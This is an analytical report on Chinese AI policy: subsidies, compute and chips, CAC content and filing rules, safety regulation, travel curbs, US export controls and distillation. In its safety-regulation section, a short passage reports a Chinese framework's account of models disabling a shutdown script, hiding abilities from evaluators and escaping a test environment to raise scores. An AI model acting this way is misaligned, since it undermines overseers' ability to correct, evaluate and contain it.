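A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. That can help a start-up adapt an existing model, but it would cover very little of a frontier training run. Although Hangzhou is home to DeepSeek and one of China's main centres of frontier research, it offers a larger reward for putting AI to use in industry than for releasing a model. It also pays companies 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

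Competition between cities also produces data centres that nobody needs. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He was complaining about duplication, so his remark is not a sign that he wants to slow AI down. The five-year plan's call for "orderly" construction has a similar purpose. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, thinks it gives central planners more say over where companies and local governments build.

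### Data centres, electricity, chips and skills

In 2022 the NDRC launched the largest national infrastructure programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which sends computing work from coastal cities to provinces with cheaper energy, through eight hubs and ten groups of data centres. Guizhou, a province with plenty of hydroelectric power, expected to have 190 EFLOPS of compute in 2026. American Affairs equates this to about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or a quarter of the compute at a single xAI site in Memphis. Guizhou's chips are spread across more than fifty data centres, which suits everyday services better than frontier training.

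Electricity is less of an obstacle. In Gui'an, Guizhou's main data centre zone, the local power company has built five substations and 130 dedicated lines. Another substation under construction will add four gigawatts, enough for several very large data centres. Power lines can supply a training cluster as easily as a cloud service, so we can't tell from them which Beijing has in mind.

Support for Chinese chips is more revealing because it has an immediate cost. Charles Sun of Yale, in the same DigiChina forum, describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage in government purchasing. He also cites reports that energy subsidies have cut power costs by up to half for some data centres with Chinese AI chips. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chipmakers, according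 to Brookings. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Chinese leaders have pressed AI developers to use domestic hardware.

Beijing has accepted some delay in return for a chip supply that Washington cannot cut off. If it cared only about having the best model next year, it would let its developers buy the best chips they could get. Its choice suggests patience, which is consistent with either modest aims or preparation for a long race.

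Companies have adjusted quickly. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips. Zhipu, a model developer in Beijing, adapted its models to Chinese chips because public-sector customers had in effect begun to require it.

The state is also training more people. AI Plus extends AI teaching to all levels of education and encourages companies to use shares and stock options to keep skilled staff. The five-year plan adds university courses in AI and chip design. Graduates could work on frontier models, but most will probably apply AI elsewhere, since few companies build such models.

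### Why announced sums overstate spending

The main national AI fund, under the finance ministry and MIIT, has 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion). Provinces that want a share usually have to add their own money. In October 2026 Wei Wei announced that the fund had invested in a batch of good projects. *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a column on Sina, pointed out that he named neither the recipients nor the amounts. Caixin's English headline described the fund as backing model developers. If so, this is the most direct evidence here of central money for models, but outsiders can't tell how much has reached frontier companies.

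Local funds show more clearly how a headline figure can mislead. *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (姚, 2026) lists a Shenzhen technology fund that has a target of 2 billion yuan but started with 600 million. A Hunan fund specialising in smart weighing equipment had raised 789 million of a planned 1 billion. Even money that investors have promised may take years to spend. An earlier round-up, *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (姚, 2026), describes a 22 billion yuan fund in Beijing that will last fifteen years. Spread evenly, that is about 1.5 billion a year, which the fund can spend on any advanced industry or on reforming state companies.

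Many of these funds also invest in other funds, so adding up their announced sizes can count the same money twice. For example, Wuhan's first city fund for AI, worth 1 billion yuan, gets part of its money from a provincial fund for humanoid robots. Provincial matching money for the national fund could also be counted twice.

Bank lending figures also need careful reading. In early 2026, some large banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by about 30 percent, according to Triolo in the DigiChina forum. Companies have to repay these loans, so any subsidy in them is much smaller than the amount lent. Totals of outstanding loans also include money that banks lent in earlier years.

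Fund totals leave out some support, including cheap electricity, tax relief on research and purchases by state-owned companies. The state is also a very large investor compared with other investors in China. Wency Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (2026) describes a technology sector that depends heavily on state-backed money. The announcements show fairly well which industries officials favour, but they are a poor guide to how much the state has spent.

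### One race or several?

Brookings argues that Americans misread China because they look for a single race to AGI. It says Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines. Moonshot, for example, has trained a model to run on less precise numbers, which take up less memory. Developers have downloaded more Chinese than American models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese companies already sell phones whose AI assistants can operate other apps, and they are preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots. Brookings attributes this pattern partly to limited access to chips and money and partly to government policy.

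The policies above support much of this account, since most of the numerical targets and many of the local rewards concern devices, agents and factories. But efficiency is hard to treat as a separate race, because a method that gets the same result from half the chips can also get a better result from all of them. Brookings itself accepts that Chinese companies are "rushing to build world-class foundation models", the large general models that other products depend on.

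Another objection is that diffusion today builds the means for a push at the frontier later. Chinese officials expect something like this. In AI Plus, the State Council wants demand for new applications to lead to scientific breakthroughs, and the five-year plan treats valuable applications as a reason to keep improving models. Paying customers give developers revenue and data. Orders for Chinese chips help manufacturers learn to make better ones. If the leadership later decided to race, it would start with more engineers, more electricity and a chip supply of its own.

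That argument is persuasive about what China could do but weaker about what it intends, because a government that wanted only economic growth and independence from American suppliers would do nearly all the same things. The conversion would also not be automatic, because heavy everyday use of AI takes up chips that researchers could otherwise have, and factory records are of little use for training a general model.

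The measures establish that Beijing wants AI in wide use and wants China to make its own chips, since it has made real sacrifices for the second aim. Beijing does not tell developers to slow down in any of them. The measures also show that it wants strong Chinese models, but apart from the 2017 plan's broad goal of world leadership by 2030, none of them sets a date or a budget for overtaking the best American systems. American Affairs concludes that the central government has not yet settled on one approach, which fits this record better than either a crash programme or indifference to the frontier. The feasibility studies for very large clusters are worth watching because, if Beijing built such a cluster and reserved it for one or two developers, diffusion would no longer be a good explanation.

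## What has Beijing restrained, and why?

The planning agency promotes AI, while the internet regulator (the CAC) decides which AI products the public may use. Most of the binding rules control content. Safety regulation is newer and is mostly guidance, although some products, such as AI companions, now have their own binding rules. Officials have also begun to restrict foreign travel by leading AI staff. These restrictions are harder to classify because they could serve several purposes.

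### What a company must do before it offers a chatbot

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the softened text that the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services for the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the government or split the country. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also assess its security and file it with the regulator. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

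The procedure a company must follow depends on whose model it uses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, a company with its own model goes through a filing that ends with the national CAC, while one that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register with the CAC's local office.

For a filing, the company tests its model against a standard from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The version of February 2024 contains exact thresholds:

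- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to discrimination. At least 90 percent of the answers it samples must pass.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled.
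- It writes at least 500 ordinary questions, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled.

Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

The company sends its results to the CAC's local office. CAC teams also run their own audits, which focus on politically sensitive questions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The whole process usually takes two to five months, as ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* reports. Beijing's city government had cut its average to two months by February 2026, partly by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

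Once the service is public, the company must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Since September 2025, it has also had to label AI-made content with both a visible notice and a tag in the file's metadata.

### Filings and penalties

Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) give the official count at different dates.

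| End of | Services filed so far | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 in ten months |

Another 955 apps had registered locally by the end of October 2026. The totals omit rejected and abandoned applications, so outsiders can't calculate an approval rate. Still, a regulator that wanted fewer chatbots probably wouldn't approve more every year. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the CAC may have relaxed partly because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, so a forbidden remark about Tiananmen does less harm to the party's control than a post that millions share.

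The CAC does punish companies. It can take down services that have not filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Prosecutors have also brought a criminal case against the founder of the AI service Alien Chat over pornographic content that its AI generated. In late 2025 the CAC was acting against missing labels and the use of AI to impersonate public figures in sales broadcasts, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

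The largest published enforcement figures come from a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI. In the campaign's first phase, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to a July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Even three months later, the CAC's lists included only 2,200 services and apps, so most of the 14,000 products had probably never filed or registered. Because "dealt with" is a loose term, the total doesn't show how many products had to close.

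### Safety regulation

AI companions, which imitate a human personality and often become a user's friend or partner, have the most developed binding safety rules. MERICS's timeline *Artificial Intelligence* dates proposed chatbot rules to December 2025. They were meant to protect children from content that encourages gambling, violence or other harm to their health. Rules for human-like services took effect in July 2026. A companion service must pass a CAC security assessment when it reaches certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, and app stores must check that services comply before listing them. The CAC's September and October filings included one human-like service. These rules also give the CAC another way to control content, but they are meant to protect users' health as well as the party.

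The May 2026 joint policy on AI agents has less force because it is only a set of "opinions". The rules for cars are stricter. In August 2026 China published its first mandatory national safety standard for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions, according to a weekly bulletin from a national engineering centre for industrial control security. Many other AI standards are voluntary, although regulators can use them when deciding whether to approve a product.

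Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, rank above all of these because the national legislature passed them. They raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan. They also added an article on AI that promotes the technology at least as much as it restrains it. In it, the state promises to support algorithm research, build up training data and compute, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives ministries a firmer basis for future rules but places no specific duty on AI developers.

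The most detailed official treatment of extreme risks is in guidance. TC260 has published an AI safety framework every year since 2024, and research institutes and companies helped write the latest one under the CAC's direction, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In a state television interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described how the framework's scope had grown. The first version focused on flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. The 2025 revision added principles for trustworthy AI and covered wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics. The third version treats agents and robots as separate sources of risk, because their actions can cause damage in the physical world.

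TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that reportedly disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to improve their scores. The committee also sees signs that AI is beginning to improve itself, and says people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will escape human control. Many Western safety researchers worry about the same dangers. But TC260 also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks. Its remedies include monitoring, emergency response and supervised trials for new products. Wen said regulators can use the framework as a yardstick even though it isn't legally binding.

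China's AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has no power to fine a company or block a model. It began work in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, and the Carnegie Endowment considers its claim to strong government support credible. A few weeks earlier, sixteen Chinese companies had announced voluntary safety commitments similar to those made by companies from around the world in Seoul in 2024.

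### Does any rule limit training?

No published Chinese rule limits how capable a model a company may train. None caps the compute used in a training run, requires a licence to start one, or orders a developer to stop if a model shows dangerous abilities.

The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. ChinaTalk reports that the CAC's registry therefore leaves out AI that companies use internally, unpublished research and services that operate only abroad. A developer could train a much stronger model and use it to help design the next one without filing anything. This is a serious gap for a regulator worried about AI that improves itself, because much of the work on such AI would happen inside the developer's laboratory.

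Some rules do affect development. Companies must obtain training data lawfully, and the filing standard limits how much unacceptable material the data may contain. The science ministry's 2023 rules on research ethics come closer to a limit on development, because they require an expert review for some projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. But the reviewers judge a project's ethics, and the rules don't cap how capable the resulting AI can be. Content control may also slow companies slightly as a side effect, because it takes up engineers' time.

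TC260's framework leaves room for stricter rules. It grades risk partly by how intelligent a system is, as well as by where and how widely people use it, and recommends stronger precautions at higher grades. The framework is only advisory so far, but if the CAC made such grades binding at the training stage, China would have the beginnings of pace restraint.

### Travel limits on AI staff

Officials have tightened travel for leading AI staff in several steps. By mid-2025, some DeepSeek employees had reportedly given up their passports because they had access to possible state secrets, and the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Wider restrictions were reported in May 2026. Top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in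 Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. The limits reportedly cover founders and executives as well as researchers, but the sources did not specify how widely they apply, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*.

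The State Council then published a 19-article regulation on entering and leaving China, summarised for Xinhua in 孙 and 李's *《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》9月15日起施行* (2026). It applies to everyone, not only people who work on AI. Since September 15, 2026, officials have been able to stop people from leaving on suspicion of endangering "industrial or technological security" by breaking rules on exports or technology trade, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define such terms loosely, and that only cases will show how they use them.

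Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised the report, adds that officials plan to expand the list. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk says that the limits are not a complete ban and that their official aim is to prevent technology leaks.

Fear of leaks explains much of what Beijing has restrained. Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for $2 billion, and Beijing later ordered it to undo the deal. CryptoRank's *Top Chinese AI talent face new overseas travel restrictions* reports that the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while they investigated. People familiar with the wider travel limits said those limits were not necessarily connected to the Manus case. China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important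 university researchers and the heads of state-owned companies. Officials now seem to treat some AI engineers at private companies the same way.

The limits on families are probably meant more to keep engineers in China than to prevent leaks. People are more likely to return from a trip if their family is still at home, and an engineer's child is unlikely to know how to train a model. Newtalk mentions speculation that officials want to stop whole families from emigrating.

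The limits also give officials power over companies. A founder who needs permission to meet foreign investors has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. This would be true even if officials only wanted to protect secrets, so it is not good evidence that they set the limits to gain power.

The travel limits are good evidence that Beijing values the model developers and chip executives they cover and fears losing them. That would be true whether Beijing was racing for AGI or only wanted a strong AI industry. Some foreigners may see the limits as a sign of a secret national project to build the most powerful AI. Besides keeping its experts, such a project would need to bring them together and give them a large share of the country's compute, and none of the reports on travel describes either step. The companies covered by the limits still compete with one another. The limits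 may also make it harder to keep talent, because Bloomberg suggests that ambitious researchers could decide to leave early in their careers, before the limits apply to them.

The motive is just as unclear in another case from September 2026. InternetUA, citing Gizmodo, reported that the CAC was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. The CAC may have wanted to keep Chinese data out of foreign hands. It may also have objected to Chinese users receiving answers from a model that had not passed its political tests.

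### Does Beijing tighten control when it feels strong?

In their history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue that the policy moves in cycles. Leaders loosen control when they feel behind in technology and tighten it when they feel strong. They are also more willing to risk damaging an industry when economic growth is high. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

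| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4 percent in 2021 | Halt to Ant Group's share listing, $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
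| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 percent in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI, delay to a national AI law |
| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 | Weak, with venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50 percent in early 2025 | Labelling rules, closer control of DeepSeek |

The best evidence for the theory is the change after ChatGPT, when the CAC abandoned an impossible standard within three months. But the shock of ChatGPT and the economic slump came at almost the same time, so this episode doesn't reveal which mattered more. The first period fits the economic part of the theory badly, because growth was healthy and control was still loose. Outsiders also can't observe the leaders' confidence directly, so they may infer it from the same policies it is supposed to explain.

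A simpler explanation for some of the rules is that the CAC regulates whatever reaches a mass audience. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms after hundreds of millions of people had begun seeing their results every day. Generative AI had more than 700 million users in China by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), so we would expect more regulation whether or not leaders felt strong.

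When Singer and Sheehan published their account in July 2025, confidence in Chinese AI was high and the economy was weak. They saw early signs of tighter control but did not predict which of these conditions would affect policy more. Later events partly support their reading. The CAC has added the companion rules and run its enforcement campaign, and travel limits have spread. In July 2026 the planning agency said it would speed up work on the national AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Chinese authorities have produced about 20 AI regulations since June 2025, according to an official cited in China Daily. But the same official also described guidelines that help schools, hospitals and businesses adopt AI, so the number alone is weak evidence of tightening.

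Over the same period, the government made other things easier. Filings rose and, at least in the capital, took less time. Beijing's AI companies raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and the city issued new measures to promote agents in July, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That month the model developer Zhipu raised about HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares in Hong Kong. By contrast, during the crackdown that began in 2020, the authorities stopped Ant Group's listing at the last minute.

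The theory therefore correctly predicted that control would grow after DeepSeek's success, but it treats control too much as a single thing that rises or falls. A Chinese company can now launch a chatbot more easily than in 2023, but its engineers may find it harder to travel abroad. The travel limits are also a poor test of the theory, because a government that felt behind would have just as much reason to keep its best engineers at home. The national AI law could be a better test. If its drafters impose heavy obligations on AI companies while the economy is still weak, that would suggest confidence in Chinese technology matters more to Beijing than growth does.

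## Is China's slower pace at the frontier chosen or forced?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones, although no published Chinese rule caps their ability. Perhaps the leadership has decided that leading isn't worth it, or perhaps it would race if it had the chips. Either way, outsiders would see delayed models, a focus on efficiency and official enthusiasm for applications. Official statements hardly help distinguish the two explanations, because a government that can't win a race also has good reason to say it isn't in one.

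Some predictions do differ.

| What outsiders can observe | If the slower pace is chosen | If it is forced |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | Modest, even when companies could afford more | As high as supply and money allow |
| Price of advanced foreign chips inside China | Close to the price abroad | Far above it |
| Foreign chips that Washington permits | China turns them down | China buys them quickly |
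| Use of compute once it is plentiful | Mostly everyday services | Larger training runs |

The answer may differ for companies and the state. Companies do most of the frontier training, but the state decides which foreign chips may enter the country.

### American controls through November 2026

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, including the H20. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, which in effect stopped sales, but it reversed its position in July. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the calculations common in training. Under that agreement, the US Treasury takes 25 percent of each sale. The government had licensed about ten companies by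 May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, but a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores 15,832, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, while the largest American clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips.

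Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials believe chips sold there have ended up in China.

### Chip supply, spending and the gap between models

China's official statistics count all integrated circuits together, so they don't show how many AI chips the country makes. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a researcher who estimates that the AI compute inside China comes in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips, and chips obtained by evading US export controls. The smuggled share is especially uncertain. The same researcher estimates that about 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 10 percent is in China.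 If both estimates are right, Chinese-made chips inside China supply only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute.

Chipmakers plan to produce much more, but their schedules are uncertain. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, intends to mass-produce its V900 chip in 2027. Its successor, the J900, should also reach mass production in 2027 according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), but in 2028 according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *阿里巴巴料明年雲業務收入增30%至45%*. The news site ifeng reported in December 2026 that Chinese manufacturers also have trouble with high-bandwidth memory, the most advanced production processes, links between chips, and software. This is why some Chinese data centres are partly idle while companies can't find enough clusters suitable for training large models.

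American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). An industry insider told Chinese reporters that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would spend about 450 billion yuan (roughly $67 billion) that year, an estimate the company has not confirmed. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made 166 billion yuan of capital expenditures in the first nine months of the year, up 179 percent on a year earlier. Its third-quarter capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan was larger than its net profit.

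Companies that had chosen a slow pace would not spend like this or pay the prices described in the Reuters report *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Chinese companies have also tried to buy large numbers of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026) reported that Nvidia might be able to fill only 5 to 10 percent of those orders. By November the orders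 had reportedly reached $70 billion and Nvidia could deliver about 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. Buyers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so these totals probably exaggerate demand. The unfilled orders also show that part of the shortage comes from Nvidia's limited supply.

Despite this, Chinese models have stayed fairly close. In May 2026 CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* put the American lead at "mere months, as opposed to years". That was a judgment rather than a measurement. Outsiders can only compare released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. A six-month lag also means a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. Still, staying within months of the leader with about a seventh of its compute takes serious effort.

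### Tencent and Alibaba in November 2026

Alibaba and Tencent both reported their results in the week of the new American rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that its next Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Tencent expected little trouble with inference (running a model after training), because a fairly small number of Chinese chips would be enough. Despite the delay, its Hunyuan team was still planning a much bigger model (Yicai Global, *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*).

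Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue grew by 53 percent over the year. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expected cloud growth to slow to between 30 and 45 percent, then return to 50 percent or more by 2028. Caixin reported that Alibaba may also lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

These statements are good evidence of constraint, but both companies were speaking to investors. Export controls are a convenient explanation for a late model, and other problems may have contributed. Wu said T-Head's chips could already train very large models and that the next Qwen, Alibaba's main model, was training on them. He had a reason to sound confident, because Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that frontier training still needs the most advanced processors, which Chinese companies can't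 make. The next Qwen should help show which of them is closer to the truth.

### The Nvidia chips that Beijing held back

Beijing kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell, even while Chinese companies were short of them. By May 2026, five months after Trump decided to allow the sales, reportedly no H200s had reached China. China's planning agency, the NDRC, had to approve every purchase. In July, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. According to Tom's Hardware, officials wanted each company to keep most of its allowance in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips.

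By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Together they could perform about 590 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, a common format for training. That is more than a quarter of China's official national total of 2,185 EFLOPS, if officials count at the same precision. Beijing was therefore partly responsible for China's shortage of compute.

The evidence is harder to interpret after November 17, when Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips there in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Low imports since then could result from a decision by Beijing, Washington or Nvidia.

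The best explanation is that Beijing puts self-reliance ahead of speed. Chinese chipmakers need revenue from customers to develop better designs, and they would lose many of those customers if Nvidia could sell freely. The reported rules protect their sales in inference, where Chinese chips are good enough, but make exceptions for training, where they are weakest. Officials would have had little reason to make those exceptions if they didn't care about frontier models.

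When officials chose self-reliance, they may have assumed that their companies could train overseas while Chinese chipmakers caught up. ByteDance still rents perhaps 60 to 70 percent of its compute, according to the insider's estimate, and until November it could rent advanced chips abroad without the new restrictions. If officials did make that assumption, they were less willing to fall behind than the refusal suggests.

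Beijing may instead have been holding back purchases to bargain for access to better chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, or for an end to other controls. Nvidia had lobbied hard for permission to sell the H200, and lost sales might have made it lobby for more. But the American trade representative said after the May summit between Trump and Xi that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Washington then tightened its rules in November, in the same week that the two presidents met again. Bargaining may explain when Beijing let some chips in, but it doesn't explain well why officials treated training and inference differently.

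The main evidence that Beijing fears security flaws in Nvidia's chips concerns the H20. On July 31, 2025, soon after Washington allowed sales to resume, China's internet regulator, the CAC, summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" that could let outsiders track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied there were any. The worry had some basis, because American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips be able to report their location. But a government that seriously suspected that Nvidia's chips were being used for spying would be unlikely to reserve them for training its companies' best models. Fear of a remote shutdown is a more plausible motive, because importing only a few chips would limit the damage. That fear also gives Beijing another reason to want its own supply, so it is hard to separate from the desire for self-reliance.

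### Distillation and the wish to lead

Chinese developers can make up for some of their missing compute through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. The officials are right that distillation is common, and it is not in itself illegal. The American complaint is stronger as a claim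 of breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Brookings considers it only a partial explanation, because distillation has limits and Chinese companies have published real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. Nobody has published an estimate of how far behind Chinese models would be without distillation.

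A company that relies on distillation needs another company to build a stronger model first. It can stay close for little money, but the data it copies mostly reflects what the stronger model can already do. That would suit a company or government that wants good models for its economy and is happy to let Americans pay for the discoveries. It would also suit one that wants to lead later, because copying frees chips and engineers for original work. Tencent is investing heavily in large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and so depends less on another model's answers. DeepSeek has developed its own way to process long texts with less computing. A company content to follow would have less need for such work, so these investments suggest a wish to lead, and they are better evidence of a company's aims than its use of distillation.

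All of this concerns companies, and the accusation against them doesn't show that the leadership ordered the distillation. That same month, the CAC reportedly investigated DeepSeek and Moonshot over users' queries being passed to Claude.

### What would separate choice from constraint

Beijing's handling of the H200s in Hong Kong is the first test, now that Chinese companies have more trouble renting chips abroad. If Beijing admits the chips in bulk, its earlier refusal probably depended on companies being able to rent overseas. If it still keeps them out while Tencent and others delay models, it is accepting a slower pace to help its chipmakers. The test only works if outsiders know that Nvidia and Washington are still willing to deliver. An American offer of Blackwell chips would be a clearer test, since Beijing would lose more by refusing.

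If the next Qwen is trained entirely on Alibaba's chips, comes out on time and performs about as well as rivals trained on Nvidia's, the chip shortage is less of an obstacle than Sun believes. Any remaining lag would then need another explanation, such as a lack of money or skill, or a decision to aim lower.

The best test will come when China has plenty of compute, perhaps in 2027 or 2028 if T-Head and other Chinese chipmakers meet their plans. Signs of this would be falling prices for H200 servers and companies no longer blaming chip shortages for late models. China's earlier pace would look forced if the state then reserved the best chips for one or two frontier developers, but chosen if it sent most of them to hospitals, factories and provincial cloud services and companies' training runs stayed much smaller than American ones.

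Companies might also use their own chips for much larger training runs without help or interference from Beijing. Wu expects extra capacity to let Alibaba "control and pace" how quickly it produces new models. In that case, larger runs would show that Alibaba had been constrained and that the state was willing to let it race, but not that the state had its own racing programme.

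## Does Beijing aim at AGI or superintelligence?

If Chinese companies get plenty of chips, what happens next will depend partly on who in China wants artificial general intelligence (AGI) and how badly. The heads of several AI companies say openly that they want it. It is harder to tell whether the leadership does, partly because the Chinese term for AGI has two meanings.

### One Chinese term, two English ones

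In Chinese, *rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or suitable for many uses. Chinese writers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* both for AGI in the American sense and for general-purpose AI, which is any system that can handle many kinds of task, including an ordinary chatbot. A translator has to pick one, and choosing "AGI" can make a routine industrial policy sound like a bid for human-level machines.

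In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo stressed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and an "innovation ecosystem" for it. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer treats this as a shift toward AGI. The sceptic replies that a *People's Daily* article soon contrasted the term with specialised AI, which does one job, so the term meant only systems that can do several.

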